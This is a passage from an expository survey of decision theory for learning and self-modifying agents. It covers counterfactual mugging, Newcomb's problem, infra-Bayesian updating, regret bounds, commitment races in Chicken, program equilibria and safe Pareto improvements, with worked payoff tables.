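In the weekly mugging, such an agent records −$100 for paying after heads and $0 for refusing. After tails it has no choice to make, so it never attributes the $1,000 to its habit of paying. It therefore learns to refuse and earns nothing.

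Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied the general case in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that when rewards depend on the agent's policy, value-based learners can converge only to "ratifiable" policies and may never reach the best one. A policy is ratifiable if no other action would do better with the environment held as it is under that policy.

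Newcomb's problem shows the effect. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking only the opaque box. If its accuracy is α, it fills the opaque box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The average reward is highest at p = 1 whenever α is above 0.55. But when a learner has settled on some p and still experiments, the chance that the box is full in a given round is the same whichever action it takes. Taking both boxes therefore always earns $1 more, so the learner can't stay at p = 1. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns $1 a round instead of $10 against a perfect predictor.

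The learner's eventual choice depends on what the predictor foresees. If the predictor foresees every act, including the learner's experiments, the learner finds that taking one box earns $10 and taking both earns $1, so it settles on one box.

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for learners with limited computing power. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. Such an agent learns to take the $10 in the choice between $5 and $10, where the logical inductor failed. Whenever it tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and you will get $10", it gets $10, so it comes to follow that hypothesis.

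This standard helps less with the mugging. If each request for money counts as a separate decision, a hypothesis that recommends paying can truthfully promise only −$100, while one that recommends refusing can promise $0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that agents meeting the standard can converge to when they play games with each other. Such theorems usually allow a wide range of outcomes, so the standard may be little help in predicting which one the agents will reach.

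### Infra-Bayesianism

These learners judge an action only by the rewards that follow it. Infra-Bayesianism also tracks the value of the agent's policy in cases that did not occur. Appel and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Their main aim was to help agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment, but they also said the theory leads naturally to an implementation of UDT.

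Bayesian guarantees generally require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. This is unrealistic when the world includes the agent itself and other agents just as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might specify that a coin is fair without specifying how a rival will behave. Formally, it is a set of possibilities, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to its members.

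Each member is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value called the offset. For a utility function u, the member's value is

λ · E_μ[u] + b.

The agent rates each policy by the lowest value that any member gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0.

When the agent observes an event, it updates every member. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains the three parts of the result:

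- μ becomes the ordinary conditional distribution, given the event.
- λ is multiplied by the probability that the event would occur.
- b increases by the value at stake in the cases where the event doesn't occur, weighted by their probability.

Ordinary conditioning keeps only the first part, which is V(x, e₁) in the notation used for Good's theorem, and drops V(x, e₂). The infra-Bayesian rule stores V(x, e₂) in the offset. According to a discussion of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the rule therefore differs from conditioning each distribution in a set separately.

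If the set has only one member, that member's offset is the same whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't affect the choice. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in simulations that an agent with a one-member set behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. With several members, the agent's action can change which one is the worst case, which is how the theory represents an environment that depends on the agent's policy.

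### Updating on heads and still paying

Brittany Gelb models counterfactual mugging in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. The agent's belief has two members, one in which the predictor expects the agent to pay after heads and one in which it expects a refusal. Because the predictor is perfect, any history in which the agent acts against the prediction is a logical contradiction. The model assigns such histories zero loss, the best possible outcome, so a wrong prediction can never make a policy look bad.

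With this report's stakes, the best possible outcome is $1,000. Before the toss, the policies are worth:

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½(−$100) + ½($1,000) = $450 | ½($1,000) + ½($0) = $500 | $450 |
| Refuse | ½($1,000) + ½($1,000) = $1,000 | ½($0) + ½($0) = $0 | $0 |

The $500 includes a contradiction after heads, and so does the $1,000 for refusing. The agent plans to pay.

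Now the coin lands heads and the agent updates. Both members get a weight of ½. The member in which the predictor expects payment gets an offset of ½ × $1,000 = $500, because that is what tails would have contributed. The other gets an offset of zero. The agent then compares:

- Paying is worth $500 + ½(−$100) = $450 on the first member and $0 + ½($1,000) = $500 on the other, so its worst case is $450.
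- Refusing is worth $500 + ½($1,000) = $1,000 on the first member and $0 + ½($0) = $0 on the other, so its worst case is $0.

These are the numbers from before the toss. The agent has updated on heads, and its distributions now cover only what happens after heads, but it still pays. Without the offsets, paying would have a worst case of −$50 and refusing a worst case of $0, so it would refuse. (The full rule also rescales the members afterwards, which doesn't change their ranking.)

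Since the agent's ratings don't change, its earlier self never has a reason to bind its later choices. Appel describes this dynamic consistency as a surprisingly easy theorem in the infra-Bayesian setting. The agent doesn't need to have planned its response to heads, but to calculate the value of the branches that did not occur, it must know what it would do in them.

An infra-Bayesian agent also needs hypotheses that already include the chance of tails, the size of the prize and the rule that links the prize to the agent's behaviour after heads. In Nesov's version, where nobody announces the game before the toss, the agent pays only if its original beliefs allowed for such a game and gave it enough importance. The theory replaces the single prior with a more forgiving kind of initial belief, but the agent's behaviour still depends on that belief.

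Gelb says that infra-Bayesian decision theory can be seen as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent could run it as code. An agent using it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay when it receives the termite letter, as an FDT agent does. The theory also doesn't need a graph of which computations depend on which. But in Gelb's models, the designer writes the predictor's rule into the hypothesis by hand, so the models don't show how an agent would come up with that rule.

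### Predictions that the agent never tests

The method fails on the earlier open-box version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect. The best policy is to take only box B when it is full, which earns $1,000,000.

Suppose an agent adopts that policy but considers a member in which the predictor expects it to take both boxes on seeing B full. In that member B is empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one. The best it can do is take both boxes when B is empty, for $1,000, and it is indifferent about what to do when B is full.

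Gelb's condition for avoiding this is "pseudocausality". Let π* be an optimal policy, and let π be any policy that agrees with π* in every situation that has a positive probability of arising under π. The problem is pseudocausal if, for some choice of π*, every such π is also optimal. In other words, an agent with a worse policy must have some chance of reaching a situation where it departs from π*. The open-box problem fails this condition because an agent that would take both boxes if it saw them full never sees them full.

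If a problem is pseudocausal and the agent faces it repeatedly, the best loss in the infra-Bayesian model converges to the best loss in the real problem. As the agent cares more and more about the distant future, policies that become optimal for the model also become optimal for the real problem.

A little noise can restore the condition. Suppose the predictor fills B with probability ε even for agents that would take both boxes. An agent that takes B alone will then sometimes contradict a member that expects it to take both. If ε is 1 percent, the probability that no contradiction has occurred is about 37 percent after 100 rounds and below 1 percent after 500. Noise doesn't help in a single round, but over enough rounds the false prediction stops being the worst case, and taking B alone becomes the best policy.

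### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues built the first small working version of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It succeeded on Newcomb's problem, but this is weak evidence about learning, because they gave the learner the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn.

Their other main experiment does involve learning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like the levers of two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe, with only these payoffs, or risky, in which case the arm that pays more often also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but prepares for the worse of the two worlds.

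| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99 percent | Bayesian, prior of 99 percent | 9.6 |
| 99 percent | Bayesian, prior of 1 percent | 609.6 |
| 1 percent | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1 percent | Bayesian, prior of 1 percent | 0.4 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent repeatedly pulled the dangerous arm and suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. With an accurate prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 was equivalent to 99 such pulls, so it gave up nearly all the benefit of learning which arm had the higher reward.

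An agent can also be so cautious that it learns nothing. In another test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the higher minimum, even if the other has given better rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary might be making the other arm look attractive. They also note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull the same arm.

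### The regret bounds of 2025

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how fast an agent can learn when its models assign a set of probability distributions to each action. In every round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, taking the whole history into account. A model's guaranteed reward is the highest average reward the agent can secure against nature's worst choices. Regret is the shortfall from that guarantee, and an algorithm has to keep it low for every model that is true of the environment.

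This is a more modest target than the best policy for the environment. If a true model specifies only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, an agent that averages 0.7 per round has no regret on that model, even if the arm's actual average is 0.8. Appel and Kosoy chose this target because regret may have to grow exponentially with episode length under the usual alternative, which compares the agent with the best action in hindsight.

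Whether a set of models is learnable depends mainly on a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent must risk from models that its own choices would hardly distinguish from its current estimate. Let ε be how close two models must be to count as hard to distinguish. Then:

- The models are learnable, with regret growing no faster than T to some power below 1, if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent has a good enough way of estimating. "Good enough" means that both its total inaccuracy and its total over-optimism grow more slowly than T.
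- They are not learnable in this sense if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

They construct such an estimator for a finite set of models and observations. Like logical induction, it works as a prediction market, and it includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

They apply the theory to tasks with T episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, where nature partly controls what each action leads to. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows at most as fast as

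H√(S³AT).

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the bounds also differ in other factors. The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it's an open question whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T. Each episode starts afresh, so no trap can outlast an episode.

The game of Chicken shows how much commitment power such a guarantee provides. If a driver's model allows her rival to do anything, the most she can secure is −1, by always swerving, and a low-regret algorithm may always swerve. Suppose instead that in one of her models the rival swerves against any driver whose policy is to dare no matter what. In Appel and Kosoy's framework an "action" can be a policy for a whole episode, so this model guarantees her 1. A low-regret algorithm must eventually earn nearly 1 a round if the model is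 true, but if it is false, she may crash several times before she finds out. These crashes count in the theory as a temporary loss, so the bound doesn't help a driver who can crash only once.

### Choosing action by action

UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, and *UDT1.01* calculates how many there can be. Suppose an agent sees one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each of ten steps. It could face 1,023 different histories before the last step, so it has 2¹⁰²³ (about 10³⁰⁸) policies to compare. Appel therefore looks for conditions under which an agent can choose each action separately, as in UDT 1.0, and still do nearly as well.

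The main condition is that the environment is "affine", meaning that the probability of each observation changes in proportion to the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the effects of different actions add up. A single number can then describe how much an action in one situation influences an observation in another. In the ten-step example, describing all these influences takes about two million numbers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces this to about two thousand by tracking only how each action affects expected utility. For example, an agent can learn from experience roughly how much a policy of keeping secrets helps overall, without knowing exactly where it helps.

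Counterfactual mugging suits this approach well. If the agent would pay with probability x and receives the prize with the same probability, its expected gain is $450x, so any increase in x helps. The approach is poorly suited to the green and red buttons, because an agent that improves one choice at a time can get stuck on red, as it can under UDT 1.0. Appel accepts this risk and aims for a policy that no single change would improve and that is probably good in practice.

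The agent must also decide whose beliefs to use when it estimates these effects, since its beliefs change as it learns. Appel's rule depends on what the action affects:

| What the action affects | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| What happens afterwards | Its present beliefs |
| What happened earlier, because someone predicted the action | Those of the past self that expected to be affected |
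| Branches that did not occur | Those of its latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur |

In the mugging with a coin of unknown bias, the agent had already seen the demonstration flips when it last did not know the result of the flip that counts. It therefore uses everything it learned from the demonstration flips and ignores only that result. It refuses after ten heads in ten demonstration flips, which is the right policy if the predictor considers what the agent would have done after the same run of heads.

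The rule helps less when an agent starts with an even chance of being in Lizard World and then meets the mugger on Earth. Its most recent self that did not know which world it was in is its original self, so the lizards still have influence. However, Appel allows an agent to break an earlier promise if the present consequences turn out to matter far more than its past self expected.

The case for letting later selves decide resembles Good's theorem, with a later self's estimates in place of the result of an observation. For this to favour waiting, an agent must also assume that, for every action A,

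the value of committing to A now ≤ the expected value of A as its later self will estimate it.

Appel calls this the most critical and dubious assumption. It fails in Chicken when a driver's rival notices commitments but can't predict choices. If she throws away her steering wheel, her rival swerves and she gets 1. But if she waits and her rival dares, her later self will value daring at −10. The assumption also fails if an agent expects its later estimates to be systematically wrong.

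Appel adds a correction term for such cases. If the agent thinks these cases are rare and limits how much they influence it, the ordinary consequences of its actions will probably decide most of its choices. How often learning does harm is disputed, and Appel admits to still being somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self.

The algorithm has not appeared in the series. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) promised it for the eighth of ten posts, but the index lists only five. The fifth is about how a logical inductor could hold beliefs about exponentially many possibilities. Diffractor considered this an important step, but not quite enough to make a logical inductor work with UDT1.01.

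## Updating on everything and making commitments explicitly

Most of the proposals so far have the agent keep acting on some early belief after it has learned better. The opposite policy, which a sophisticated agent follows, is to update on everything and, whenever a promise or threat looks useful, to bind oneself by ordinary means such as a contract, a deposit or a change to one's own program.

When the predictor announces the counterfactual mugging before the toss, this agent can sign a contract to pay, and it does about as well as an updateless agent. It chooses the terms using everything it knows when it signs. An agent that has seen that it is on Earth gives Lizard World a probability of zero, so no bribe from the lizards, however large, affects what it signs.

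Learning first also lets an agent fit its commitment to its rival. Suppose a driver in Chicken thinks her rival is equally likely to be stubborn or adaptive, and she can find out which from his record before either moves. If he is adaptive, she throws away her steering wheel where he can see it and gets 1. If he is stubborn, she swerves and gets −1. This plan averages 0, while throwing away the wheel without checking averages −4.5. As before, the plan to check first fails if an adaptive rival who expects the check can make himself stubborn beforehand.

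### Wyeth's case against an early prior

Cole Wyeth argued for this policy in 2025. He works on topics close to UDT but describes himself as a bit of an outsider to its development. He worked out his argument in conversations with Demski, decision theorist Daniel Herrmann, and several others at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

Wyeth begins with consistency, the idea behind most arguments for Bayesian reasoning. An inconsistent agent is open to a Dutch book, and conditioning also keeps an agent's beliefs consistent over time. Wyeth accepts that consistency is a powerful standard, but he thinks it fails when an agent must also stay consistent with its initial beliefs, because that can stop the agent from ever acting on what it learns.

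A bad prior is usually tolerable for an agent that updates, because evidence tends to bring reasonable priors into agreement. Suppose a coin has either a 75 percent or a 25 percent chance of landing heads. One agent starts 99 percent sure that the coin favours heads, and another starts 99 percent sure that it favours tails. After seeing 15 heads in 20 flips, both are more than 99.8 percent sure that it favours heads.

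Now suppose a predictor asks for $100 if the coin favours heads. If the coin favours tails, the predictor pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100. An updateless agent with the first prior values a policy of paying at 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$89, and one with the second prior values it at $989. The first agent therefore refuses to pay and the second pays, whether they have seen 20 flips or 20,000, even though by then they agree about the coin. This is what Wyeth means when he argues that deferring to an early prior magnifies any errors in it.

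The damage depends on how early the prior is, and the updateless decision theorists Wyeth spoke to did not agree on how early it should be. On the strongest view, the agent should honour every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Wyeth doubts that any prior is safe to use this way unless it reflects near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

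A defender might answer that such an agent does best across all mathematically possible worlds, even if it does badly in this one. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe those worlds exist. He also doubts that an agent with realistic computing power could form preferences about them, and he expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete agents that also care about other worlds.

The agent could instead start from the time of its creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. But then it could simply make its commitments at that time. Wyeth thinks the only reason for an updateless agent to reconstruct them later is that it can't think through every possible commitment at once. He therefore sees UDT as partly a theory about limited computing power, which makes him especially critical of applying it to mathematics. He says he wouldn't build a robot that also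 defers to its early mathematical beliefs, since it may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

He allows that UDT could avoid his objection with a prior constructed so that nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent has become intelligent, but nobody has produced such a prior. His argument is also weaker against Demski's Eventual Learning, which moves the prior forward in time, than against an agent that always keeps its first prior.

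### Choosing a policy with present knowledge

Wyeth's alternative is an EDT agent that chooses policies as well as acts. It conditions on everything it knows, including the mathematics it has worked out. It then picks the policy that would be the best news given its current probabilities and binds itself to it, rewriting its own program if necessary. Writers on LessWrong call the result "Son of EDT", meaning whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into.

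The mugging with a coin of unknown bias shows how this agent uses evidence. Suppose the agent has watched five demonstration flips, all heads, when it hears the rules. It puts the chance of heads at 6/7 and commits to paying, because the commitment has an expected value of about $57. If it has watched ten flips, all heads, the expected value is about −$8, so it declines to commit.

The agent follows EDT rather than CDT, which affects the commitments it will make. A CDT agent will commit to cooperating with a distant twin only if the commitment has some causal effect on what the twin does. An EDT agent may also count the commitment as evidence of what the twin will do. Wyeth expects his agent to succeed in problems like Newcomb's as long as it anticipated facing them, and he thinks it is reasonable to ask no more than that.

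He admits that an agent that can modify itself without restriction probably has many of UDT's problems. It may start rewriting itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing, and its first mistaken beliefs would then shape every later version. In a counterlogical mugging, for example, an arbitrary early belief that the digit is almost certainly even could lead it to commit to refusing.

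Wyeth gives two reasons to expect less damage than from UDT. The agent may have to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to modify itself, and at each modification it uses all the mathematics it has done so far. How much this helps depends on what the agent discovers first, since it might recognize the value of commitments long before it has sensible beliefs about what to commit to.

His other answer is that nobody should give a newly created agent the tools to alter itself unless they can undo the changes and start again. He regards such self-modification as a danger for any decision theory, not just EDT. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves the designers to decide when the agent is mature enough to commit, which the theory was supposed to determine.

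Because EDT doesn't tile, the agent may also keep modifying itself in increasingly obscure ways until nobody can describe what it has become. Wyeth suspects that the end result would be intelligible, though perhaps not a single tidy theory. Researchers could still work out how it would behave in the problems they care about. He adds that people who debate decision theory already do what he recommends, because they use all they know about the actual world to decide which policy would make the best agent.

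### What an agent loses by waiting

An agent gains nothing by committing after a prediction has been made, unless the predictor foresaw the commitment. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are open, an agent that the predictor will inspect tomorrow can bind itself today to take only box B if that box is full, and will probably get $1,000,000. But if the predictor inspected the agent yesterday and saw that it would take both boxes, box B is already empty, and the agent will get only $1,000 even if it binds itself now.

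The agent also loses the $450 in a mugging it didn't foresee, such as Nesov's, because it had no chance to sign a contract before it heard the result.

An agent that judges dispositions instead of acts still forgoes this money if it judges them by its updated beliefs. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, raises this objection against MacAskill's "global" version of CDT, which evaluates dispositions and rules as well as acts. If the world is deterministic, tails was never going to happen, so an agent that has seen heads assigns no value to what a disposition to pay would have earned after tails. It therefore values the disposition at −$100, the same as the act of paying.

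Macé and colleagues point out that in a commitment race, agents that others know to be updateless have a strategic advantage over updateful ones. If an agent waits, its rival may commit first, and the agent that waited then gives way.

*Deference and Decision* (listed on PhilPeople as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*) shows that there is also a conflict between two principles. The first, which is central to the case for updating, is that you should never use the value of events your evidence rules out. The second is that if you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, you should already do the same. No decision theory that agrees with CDT and EDT wherever those two agree can satisfy both principles.

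Learning from evidence and keeping commitments can clash in a two-sided mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid after the other result. An agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses once it has heard either result. But if it has to give a single binding answer before the toss, it agrees to pay, for a gain of $900, although it knows that it would refuse once it was better informed. An updateless agent pays whether it is asked before or after the toss, but after the toss it does so only by giving weight to a result that its evidence has ruled out.

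### One commitment to cover everything

An agent can prepare for situations it hasn't foreseen by making a general commitment. Schmied recommends making a single "great commitment" as soon as possible, namely to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in a desert with no money on him. A near-perfect predictor will drive him to the city only if it predicts that he will pay $1,000 once he gets there. A hitchhiker who decides afresh at the cash machine has no reason to pay, so the predictor leaves him in the desert. If he has made the great commitment, he will pay even if he had never considered such a situation, so the predictor rescues him.

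People can apparently bind themselves like this to some extent without outside help. Telling yourself in the evening to get up early can be enough to get you up, even if you don't feel like it in the morning. Schmied considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in a case as extreme as Bomb, where keeping it means burning to death.

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but its content depends on which of the agent's beliefs are used to judge what "would have been good". If they are the beliefs the agent holds when it commits, the agent becomes updateless from then on, with a better prior than it was created with. It pays in muggings it didn't foresee, but keeps any mistakes it hadn't yet corrected when it committed. If they are the beliefs the agent will hold when it has to act, a commitment to pay after heads would not have been good, because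 the agent will know by then that the coin landed heads. It then refuses to pay, so the commitment achieves nothing. This is Soto's dilemma again, although a mature prior makes the first option much less dangerous.

Predictions made before the great commitment remain a problem in principle. Schmied thinks people can ignore these predictions, because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough to tell whether they would follow FDT or merely make the great commitment later. This argument is reasonable for people but less reassuring for an artificial agent, whose code others may have studied before it ran.

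One participant in the discussion of updatelessness compared it with the effects of trauma. Someone who flies into a rage when mistreated in a certain way is much harder to mistreat in that way. But people often acquire such dispositions when they are young and have few options, and keep them once better options appear. The comparison favours commitments made deliberately in adulthood, though the rage protects someone from people they met before they had thought about commitments.

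### Programs that read each other

A promise to dare whatever happens is a crude commitment, because the agent must then treat a cooperative rival like a stubborn one. An agent can instead commit to a way of responding to the other party's commitment. Game theorists study this with games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and then chooses the action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

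In Chicken, suppose both drivers submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, swerve; otherwise, dare." The programs match, so both swerve and each driver gets 0. If one driver submits a different program, the other's program dares and the first driver gets at most −1, so neither has a reason to change.

This arrangement lets the drivers learn a great deal without losing commitment power. Each can use everything she knows when she writes her program. The program can then get complete information about the rival's program without weakening her position, because she has already fixed how it responds to that information.

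The program above is fragile, since a rival program that differed only by an extra space would fail the test, and both players would crash. A sturdier design simulates the rival's program instead of comparing texts. To keep the two programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance, at every level of simulation, of stopping and choosing an action.

There are also too many equilibria. "Always dare" and "always swerve" form one, because the driver who always swerves would get −10 instead of −1 if she dared. In general, programs can support any average payoffs that the drivers could produce together, as long as each driver gets more than the −1 she can guarantee herself by always swerving. The drivers therefore still need to settle on an equilibrium before they submit their programs, and they will disagree about which is best.

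The drivers must also write their programs without having read each other's, even though the programs themselves read each other. Suppose a driver finds out that her rival has already submitted "always dare" and can't withdraw it. Swerving gets her −1, and no program that punishes him gets her more. If she updates and then chooses the best program, she submits one that swerves. Her rival therefore gains by submitting first, which restarts the race to commit.

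### Daring one time in eleven

Instead of answering a stubborn rival with certain disaster, a program can apply the mixed rule described earlier, which risks a crash only some of the time. Suppose yours dares with probability q against a program that always dares. The rival then expects

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q,

and you expect

(1 − q) × (−1) + q × (−10) = −1 − 9q.

Each of you would have had an expected payoff of 0 if you had coordinated, whether you both swerved or tossed a fair coin to decide who could dare. When q = 1/11, a rival who always dares also has an expected payoff of 0, so he gains nothing by refusing to coordinate.

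| How often you dare against a rival who always dares | His payoff | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −1 |
| One time in eleven | 0 | −1.82 |
| One time in two | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Always | −10 | −10 |

The punishment leaves you 0.82 worse off than giving way would. You would set q slightly above 1/11 so that an adaptive rival strictly prefers to coordinate.

A mild punishment also limits the harm from misunderstandings. Suppose two programs both intend to coordinate but fail to recognize each other, so each dares one time in eleven. They crash one time in 121, and each driver's expected payoff is about −0.08. If both programs had instead responded by always daring, each driver would have got −10.

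The same approach can help when two parties disagree about what is fair. The reader who suggested the mixed rule to Soto also proposed a fallback for such cases. Your program should do as well for you as it can while limiting the rival to what he would have received under your standard of fairness, minus a small penalty that gives him a reason to move towards that standard.

In the earlier example, A and B divide $10. A's standard gives her $6.67 and B $3.33, while B's standard gives them $5 each. If A offers her split, B's program can accept it with a probability of three quarters. A then expects $5, which is what she would have got by accepting B's standard, and B expects $2.50. If B offers his split, A's program can accept it with a probability of two thirds, and each expects about $3.33. The small penalty makes all these probabilities slightly lower. Neither gains by insisting on a standard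 the other rejects, and when they disagree about the standard they lose only part of the $10 on average, whereas with unconditional commitments they would have lost all of it.

The reader hoped to design agents for which no information is ever dangerous. Soto doubted that an agent could adopt such a scheme without risk, because the thinking needed to coordinate may itself seem too risky in a commitment race. The scheme works if the agents begin confident enough that the others will play their part, or if they consider it safe enough to investigate. Soto thought this kind of coordination was among the likelier ways for agents that can affect each other to avoid conflict.

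Soto asks why an agent should still risk the crash once it knows that the rival is daring, and the question applies here too. An agent that decided again at this point would swerve, so the punishment deters only rivals who can see that the program will run as written. An agent that updates on everything can write such a program, but it can't reconsider the program's output after reading the other side's program.

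### Improving on conflict without agreeing who should win

A safe Pareto improvement takes a more modest approach. It leaves open who gets their way and changes only what happens in each case, so that nobody is worse off than they would have been and someone may be better off. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.)

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea for people who let representatives play a game on their behalf. Suppose two car owners each send a chauffeur to play Chicken. Neither owner can say how likely the chauffeurs are to crash. The owners agree to fit padded bumpers, which reduce the harm a collision does from 10 to 2, and to have both chauffeurs drive exactly as if the harm were still 10.

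| Chauffeurs' choices | Owners' payoffs without padding | Owners' payoffs with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One dares | 1 for his owner, −1 for the other | 1 for his owner, −1 for the other |
| Both dare | −10, −10 | −2, −2 |

If the chauffeurs make the same choices as before, neither owner can lose, and both gain whenever there is a collision. The owners can see this without using any probabilities or agreeing on who ought to give way.

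The owners do need to trust that the chauffeurs will treat the two games alike. A chauffeur who secretly responds to the true cost of 2 will dare whenever he thinks the other is less than 50% likely to dare, rather than less than 10%. This would benefit his owner if the other chauffeur kept to the agreement, so each owner must be able to check the other owner's instructions.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend the idea to players who do have beliefs about each other and who submit programs that can read each other. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a function f that changes each player's program separately:

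f(p) = (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)).

For every pair of programs p, both players must do at least as well under f(p) as under p, and at least one player must do strictly better for some pair.

They construct such functions by letting programs renegotiate. In outline, two programs do the following:

1. Each works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
2. If that outcome is wasteful, each program compares the outcomes that it would accept in its place with those that the other would accept.
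3. If some outcome is acceptable to both, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

For example, two programs that would otherwise both dare might renegotiate so that both swerve. If the rival's program can't renegotiate, yours does what it would have done anyway, so being able to renegotiate doesn't leave you worse off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on their beliefs, players always prefer programs that can renegotiate. The important condition is that a player doesn't expect the other side to treat her worse just because her program is willing to renegotiate. A player who thought this willingness would encourage tougher demands might prefer a program that won't renegotiate.

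An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. A further theorem shows that, under similar conditions, each player prefers to accept at least those improvements that leave her with the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. Renegotiation therefore guarantees each player that payoff, but nothing better, if both choose well by their own beliefs. They don't have to agree in advance on a particular improvement.

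How much this is worth depends on how bad conflict is:

| Game | Payoffs if they fail to agree | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| A and B divide $10, but B can use only $5 | $0, $0 | $5 for A, $0 for B |
| A and B divide $10, and both can use all of it | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve while the other dares, so the guarantee reduces a loss of 10 to 1. In the second game, every efficient division gives A at least $5, but one of them gives B nothing. In the third game, a player who gives in completely gets nothing, which is no worse than failing to agree, so the guarantee doesn't help. The guarantee protects players only when conflict would be worse for them than giving in completely.

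The guarantee also compares each pair of programs only with the improved version of the same pair, so it doesn't cover the possibility that players write more aggressive programs once conflict does less harm. Suppose renegotiation turns every crash in Chicken into −1 for each driver. Daring then gets 1 against a driver who swerves and −1 against one who dares, while swerving gets 0 and −1. Daring is now never worse than swerving, so both drivers may dare and get −1 each. Without renegotiation, if fear of the full crash led each driver to dare only one time in ten, they would average −0.1 each. The belief conditions make renegotiation attractive to each player individually, but they don't rule out both players ending up worse off.

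The parties can disagree about what is fair and start from different priors. Kokotajlo's two AGIs, with their incompatible standards of bargaining, could in principle use a safe Pareto improvement to make their conflict less destructive. But they would still have to read each other's programs, recognize which outcomes are better for both, and find at least one replacement that both will accept. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) cites a paper on safe Pareto improvements through commitments that the parties can verify afterward. Such commitments might suit agents that can't inspect each other's code beforehand.

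## The disagreements that divide the positions

Two people can agree on every payoff in the examples so far and still disagree about which agent chooses well. They may measure success differently or have different views on how often learning does harm. They may also disagree about whether capable agents with different priors would settle on compatible policies.

### From which standpoint success counts

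It might seem that an experiment could settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 people who take only box B and 1,000 people who take both boxes play Newcomb's problem with box B closed. The predictor is right about 99 percent of each group. Their average winnings are:

| Whose winnings count | Take B alone | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those who found box B full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
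| Those who found box B empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The first row favours taking B alone, as EDT recommends. The other two rows compare people who faced the same boxes, and they favour taking both, as CDT recommends. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* reports the standard reply of those who take both boxes, which is that people who take only B end up richer because the predictor gave them more to choose from, not because they choose better.

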